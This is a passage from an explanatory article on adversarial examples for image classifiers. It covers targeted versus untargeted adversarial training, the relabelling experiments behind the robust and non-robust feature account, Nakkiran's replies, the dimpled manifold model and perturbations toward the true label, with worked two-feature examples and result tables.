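| TRADES | Usual divergence attack | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES | Random target | 85.99% | 52.32% |
| Separate labels | Untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |
| Separate labels | Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| Separate labels | Least likely target | 95.67% | 34.42% |

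In all three methods, random targets give higher accuracy on unmodified images but lower robust accuracy. The drop in robust accuracy is much smaller for TRADES (0.76 points) than for standard training (5.58 points).

This is probably because the targeted attacks are weaker. Levi and Kontorovich used ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255, which leaves little room to reach a distant class. Many targeted runs probably ended with a lower loss on the true label than an untargeted run would have reached, so the network trained on easier images. The least likely label is often among the hardest to reach, and it gave the lowest robust accuracy. If this explanation is right, using a random target has much the same effect as training with a smaller perturbation budget, and the label itself may matter less than it appears to in the table.

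*Strengthening the Internal Adversarial Robustness in Lifted Neural Networks* (2025) writes targeted and untargeted training as two choices of loss in a single objective, for networks whose hidden activations are variables to optimise. This makes it easy to switch between the two, but a fair comparison also requires attacks of equal strength. A trainer could adjust the number of steps until both attacks reach the same average loss on the true label, then test both networks with AutoAttack.

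## What a perturbation toward a label adds to an image

When an attack pushes a picture of a ship toward "dog", adversarial training usually keeps the label "ship". In 2019 experiments, networks instead learned from a training set in which every image had been perturbed toward a target label and relabeled to match. These networks classified real images surprisingly well, even though the "dogs" they had trained on were perturbed ships, frogs and trucks. A targeted perturbation can therefore add something that real images of the target class share, beyond raising the target's logit in one network.

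### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. They picked a target label for each training image and lowered the network's loss on that target within a small budget (0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10).
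3. They replaced the image's label with the target.
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images alone and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The experiments used random and fixed targets. A random target is equally likely to be any class, while a fixed target depends on the true class, so every image of a ship might be given the target "dog". The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images.

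| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations must be responsible for these accuracies. Without them, random labels would contain no information about the images, and the new network would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, also without perturbations, the network would learn to label ships as dogs and would misclassify nearly every image.

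Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with a distinction between robust and non-robust features. For two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of $y\,f(x)$. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every input to make it as low as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]>0.$$

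Suppose an input has only two values. The first averages $y$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages $0.1y$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. They separate the classes equally well, each with a usefulness of 0.71. A perturbation of 0.2 lowers the first value's usefulness only to 0.57 but the second's to −0.71, so the second value is a useful, non-robust feature.

Nothing in ordinary training favors the first value. The best linear classifier gives the two values weights of 1 and 10 and is correct on 92% of inputs, so its gradient points almost entirely along the second value. A targeted attack with an L2 budget of 0.2 that starts from the average input of class −1, at (−1, −0.1), ends near (−0.98, 0.10), just across the boundary. The second value now matches an average member of the target class, but the first has hardly moved. Someone who could see only the first value would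 notice no change, although the attack has added a real feature of the target class.

### Why fixed targets give lower accuracy

A target label drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one, has no connection with the image's original class. If the draw excluded the true label, a ship's visible features would count slightly against "ship". Because the targets are random, the new network learns little from the visible content of the images and learns mostly from the perturbations.

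With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the new label very well, but a classifier that relies on it will mislabel unmodified images. Relying on the perturbation leads to correct labels, so the two have opposite effects on clean accuracy. In the two-value example, a least-squares linear classifier trained on the perturbed points gets 68% of clean points right with random targets but only 50% with fixed ones, which is no better than guessing, because the two effects happen to cancel at that budget. They did not cancel on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of 43.7% was far above chance.

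The lower figure, from fixed targets, is the stronger evidence because random targets allow another explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can then shift the feature slightly toward each new label, and a network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from that shift. Gabriel Goh, one of the commenters they were answering, had found that such leakage could produce a small amount of test accuracy. Fixed targets rule this explanation out because the feature of a cat relabelled "dog" can drop only from 1 to 0.9. It still indicates "cat", so a network that relied on it would label ordinary cats as dogs.

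Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, since networks can also learn from unperturbed images that an imperfect model has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this in their reply. A model might label a horse in a green field "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second model could learn the same association and do fairly well on real frogs. But copying explains the new network's good accuracy on unmodified images only if what it copies is useful for classifying them. And it can't be copying individual weights, because the experiment also worked when the two networks had different architectures.

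Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on images that they had perturbed toward fixed targets using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were the ones to which the ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often. Networks that pick up the same faint features as the ResNet-50 would show this pattern.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

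Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with targeted adversarial examples that don't contain useful features of the target. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack, $f$, and ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, from different random starts. His attack minimises

$$L_f(x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L_{f_i}(x',y),$$

where $L_f$ and $L_{f_i}$ are the cross-entropy losses of the respective networks. The first term is the usual targeted loss. The second keeps the other ten networks confident in the true label, so the attack avoids directions that would fool them as well.

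He tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack, counting a transfer only if the network predicted the target label. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class in the list as each image's fixed target. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 and the L2 budget was 2.5.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, true labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
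|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column counts an answer as correct if it is the class after the true one. A network that learns from the visible content of the relabelled images learns to give this answer, and a network trained on Nakkiran's images learns almost nothing else.

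These results refute the view that every adversarial example works by changing features that are useful on real images. Many readers took that view from the 2019 paper, although a footnote in it allowed for other causes. Ordinary targeted PGD may still change such features, and Nakkiran's own PGD results support this narrower claim. They show 23.7% and 33.2% accuracy on true labels, where learning from visible content alone would give almost none. Engstrom and colleagues add that his non-transferring images fit the earlier link between transfer and learning, because the images don't fool other networks and other networks don't learn from them.

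They also argue that networks trained on fixed targets rely more on the perturbation than on the visible content. Nakkiran's L2 figures for PGD support this (33.2% against 27.3%), but his L-infinity figures suggest the opposite (23.7% against 40.4%). Which influence is stronger seems to depend on the attack.

The second term in Nakkiran's construction is a step toward the true label on ten networks, so it may add features of the original class as well as avoid those of the target. This would also help explain why the new networks learned the shifted labels so well. But to fool $f$ while ten similar networks remain confident in the true label, the perturbations have to use directions that $f$ responds to and the others do not.

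Nakkiran also built a case in which the data has no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Yet once a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on nearly every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

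He also pointed out a practical consequence of the original experiment. If someone perturbed every training image toward the next class but kept its correct label, nobody inspecting the training set would find a wrong label. Yet a network trained on these images would learn to associate the next class's faint features with the current label. By renaming the labels in the fixed-target experiment, Nakkiran calculated that the network would assign 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images to the class before the true one, for example by labeling a cat as a bird.

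### The dimpled manifold account

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain adversarial examples geometrically, starting from the common view that natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. In their model, training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface everywhere, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that each training image lies on the correct side.

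The shortest way across the boundary is then to leave the surface of natural images, roughly at a right angle. A perturbation that makes the network classify a cat as "guacamole" moves the image a short distance, to a region that contains no natural images and where the network happens to output that label. The cat doesn't have to become green or mushy, because the perturbation doesn't move it toward real pictures of guacamole.

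Shamir and colleagues use the same picture to explain the relabelling experiment with two classes. In their example, the first network's boundary runs a small distance $\eta$ below the cats and $\eta$ above the guacamoles, and the attack moves each image $2\eta$ across it. The cats, relabelled "guacamole", then lie $\eta$ below the boundary, and the guacamoles, relabelled "cat", lie $\eta$ above it. A second network trained on the moved images, if it separates them by the same distance, puts its boundary in about the same place and so classifies the original cats as cats. Shamir and colleagues don't work through the ten-class version that Ilyas and colleagues tested.

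To test the model on real images, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. They changed each number in the code slightly to find the directions in which the surface runs near a given image. They then split L2 PGD perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They also ran PGD with every step confined either to directions along the surface or to directions perpendicular to it.

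$R$ is the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of its part along the surface. If the network is linear near the image and the perturbation follows the gradient, the other measurements can be calculated from $R$. The part along the surface should account for $1/R^2$ of the change in the logit difference. An attack confined to the surface should need $R$ times the distance that an unrestricted attack needs. An attack confined to the perpendicular directions should need $1/\sqrt{1-1/R^2}$ times that distance. The table compares these predictions with the measured values.

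| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, measured | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.50 |
| $R$ for a random direction | 7.00 | 4.90 | 6.48 |
| Effect of the part along the surface, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| The same, predicted from $R$ | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Distance along the surface, measured | 3.64× | 6.23× | 5.70× |
| The same, predicted from $R$ | 3.68× | 5.59× | 5.50× |
| Distance off the surface, measured | 1.03× | 1.01× | 1.02× |
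| The same, predicted from $R$ | 1.04× | 1.02× | 1.02× |

The predictions are close, so the three kinds of measurement are roughly one piece of evidence, the size of $R$. That size is not unusual, because in a space with many more dimensions than the surface, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to it. The perturbations followed the surface more than random directions would on MNIST and ImageNet, and less only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier does well on it.

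In a June 2021 video, Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine learning papers, disagreed with the account and discussed a "stretchy feature model", according to Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. The two-value example suggests a serious objection, because its perturbation is also almost perpendicular to the direction in which the data varies most, yet it follows a feature that real members of the target class have. An autoencoder with a short code keeps the largest variations and discards the faint ones, so it would probably treat the second value as lying off the surface. A nearly perpendicular perturbation could therefore either leave the natural images altogether or follow a faint feature that the autoencoder has discarded.

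The autoencoders did discard a lot. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed image was on average 7.88 away from the original in L2, while an ordinary perturbation was only about 0.3 long. (They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would correspond to a distance of just 0.55, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Even 0.55 is longer than the perturbation.)

Shamir and colleagues say that the two accounts need not conflict, and they associate off-surface directions with non-robust features. But the accounts differ in how well they explain transfer. If independently trained networks learn the same faint features, that would explain why a perturbation made for one often fools another. The dimpled manifold account doesn't readily explain why different networks should have dimples in the same off-surface directions, and Shamir and colleagues list transfer as their main open problem.

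*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a theorem about small networks whose training data lies exactly on a flat surface. Training changes the first layer's weights only along directions within the surface, so the perpendicular parts of those weights keep their random starting values. These values can give the network a large gradient away from the surface, and the gradient grows with the number of dimensions the data doesn't use. Different networks would start with different random values, so perturbations along these directions should not transfer. That fits Nakkiran's examples better than ordinary PGD examples, 52.1% of which transferred under L-infinity.

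Nakkiran depicted ordinary perturbations as a mixture of a feature component along the surface and a random component away from it. His experiments are consistent with a mixture whether or not the feature component lies along the surface.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) notes that dimension reduction does not make classifiers as robust as theory predicts, and argues that ordinary training converges poorly in the off-surface directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) takes its title from the feature-packing account introduced earlier, under which an attack could raise the target's logit without adding a pattern that real images of the target contain.

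More recent measurements suggest that a network's label guarantees little about what an image looks like. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For CIFAR-10 it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the natural images of a class occupy only about 20 dimensions. The confident "cat" region therefore extends in almost every direction from the real cat images, and most of the images in it would not look like cats to a person. An attack can move an image deep into this region, as measured by logits, without bringing it noticeably closer to any real cat image.

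### Recognisable features on adversarially trained networks

Perturbations look different when the network has had adversarial training. As Shamir and colleagues recount, Tsipras and colleagues found in a 2018 paper that small perturbations against ordinary networks look like noise, while large ones against robust networks make an image resemble the target class. The size matters because a change of 8/255 per pixel can do little to make an image look like a bird.

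The two-value example shows why training can have this effect. Ilyas and colleagues derived the covariance matrix that adversarial training learns when each class has a Gaussian distribution. If the true covariance is $\Sigma$, the learned one is

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the training budget grows. The added terms make the classifier treat the second value as much noisier than it is, and so rely on it less.

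With $\lambda=1$, the weights change from 1 and 10 to 0.38 and 0.09, and the angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class averages shrinks from 79 degrees to 8. The attack must now move the average input of class −1 by about 1.0 to reach the boundary, five times as far as before. The input ends near (−0.03, 0.13), so its first value changes from −1 almost to 0. Someone who sees only the first value would now notice the change and see it move toward the target class.

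Accuracy on clean inputs falls from 92% to 85% because the classifier has almost stopped using a useful feature. In this example, a perturbation that people can recognise requires a less accurate classifier.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. In their model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. Reaching the boundary by leaving the surface then takes a longer step, while the distance along the surface hardly changes, so more of the gradient lies along the surface. To support this, they show that perturbations against ordinary networks also look meaningful when the attack has to stay on the surface. One attack pushes a plane toward "bird" by recolouring it and shortening its wings, and another adds a loop to the top of a 7 to make a 9. On ImageNet, most attacks that stayed on the surface were still too small to change the image visibly, although one that pushed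 a shark toward "goldfish" added a small orange patch.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) supports part of this account. It separates gradients into the same two parts and finds that the part along the surface looks meaningful to people, while the perpendicular part resembles random noise. Adversarial training with an L2 budget brought the gradients significantly closer to the surface. That result also fits the feature account, since a network that stops relying on faint features will respond mainly to the large variations that people can see.

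Judging resemblance by eye has limits, because a perturbation that looks like noise when magnified may still affect people. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported that adversarial examples for image models also influence human perception. If so, some of what these perturbations add is not specific to artificial networks.

### When the target is the true label

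An attacker can also set the target to the true label. In the earlier three-class example, this only moved a correctly classified point away from one boundary. Targeting the true label has more interesting uses when the classifier is unsure or wrong.

In the two-value example, an input of class +1 at (−1, 0.05) has a second value that favours the correct class but a first value that looks like the other class. The classifier gives the true label a probability of only 27%. An L2 step of 0.2 toward the true label moves the input to about (−0.98, 0.25) and raises that probability to 95%. The first value is as misleading as before, but the probability rises because the second value is now larger than it is for most real members of the class.

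Applying this step to every input raises the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92% to 99.8%. An attacker with the same budget can lower it to 50% by taking the step in the opposite direction.

*Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) changes the object instead of the classifier. It optimises a patch or a surface texture to lower the loss on the object's true label, so that a vision system recognises the object more reliably, including in poor conditions. A company that owns a drone, for instance, could use this method to design the pattern on its landing pad. In the two-value example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both values lowers the accuracy from 92% to 79%. If every input is first moved by the step toward its true label, accuracy under the same noise is 95%, because the step increases the margin and larger noise is needed to cause an error.

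The same calculation can make a poor classifier look accurate. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call an input hypocritical if the classifier originally gets it wrong and a small perturbation makes the answer correct. Someone selling a poor classifier could deceive a buyer by applying such perturbations to the test images. The images would look normal and have the right labels, so a check for mislabelled data would find nothing, and the classifier's errors would reappear only on unaltered images.

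Robust accuracy measures only how far perturbations can lower accuracy, so it doesn't reveal this kind of manipulation, which raises it. The natural check is to test the classifier on images the seller has never handled. Adversarial training also limits the deception, since it makes the classifier less sensitive to perturbations in both directions. In the two-value example, the adversarially trained classifier is correct on 85% of clean inputs, and a perturbation budget of 0.2 can lower that figure only to 79% or raise it only to 89%.
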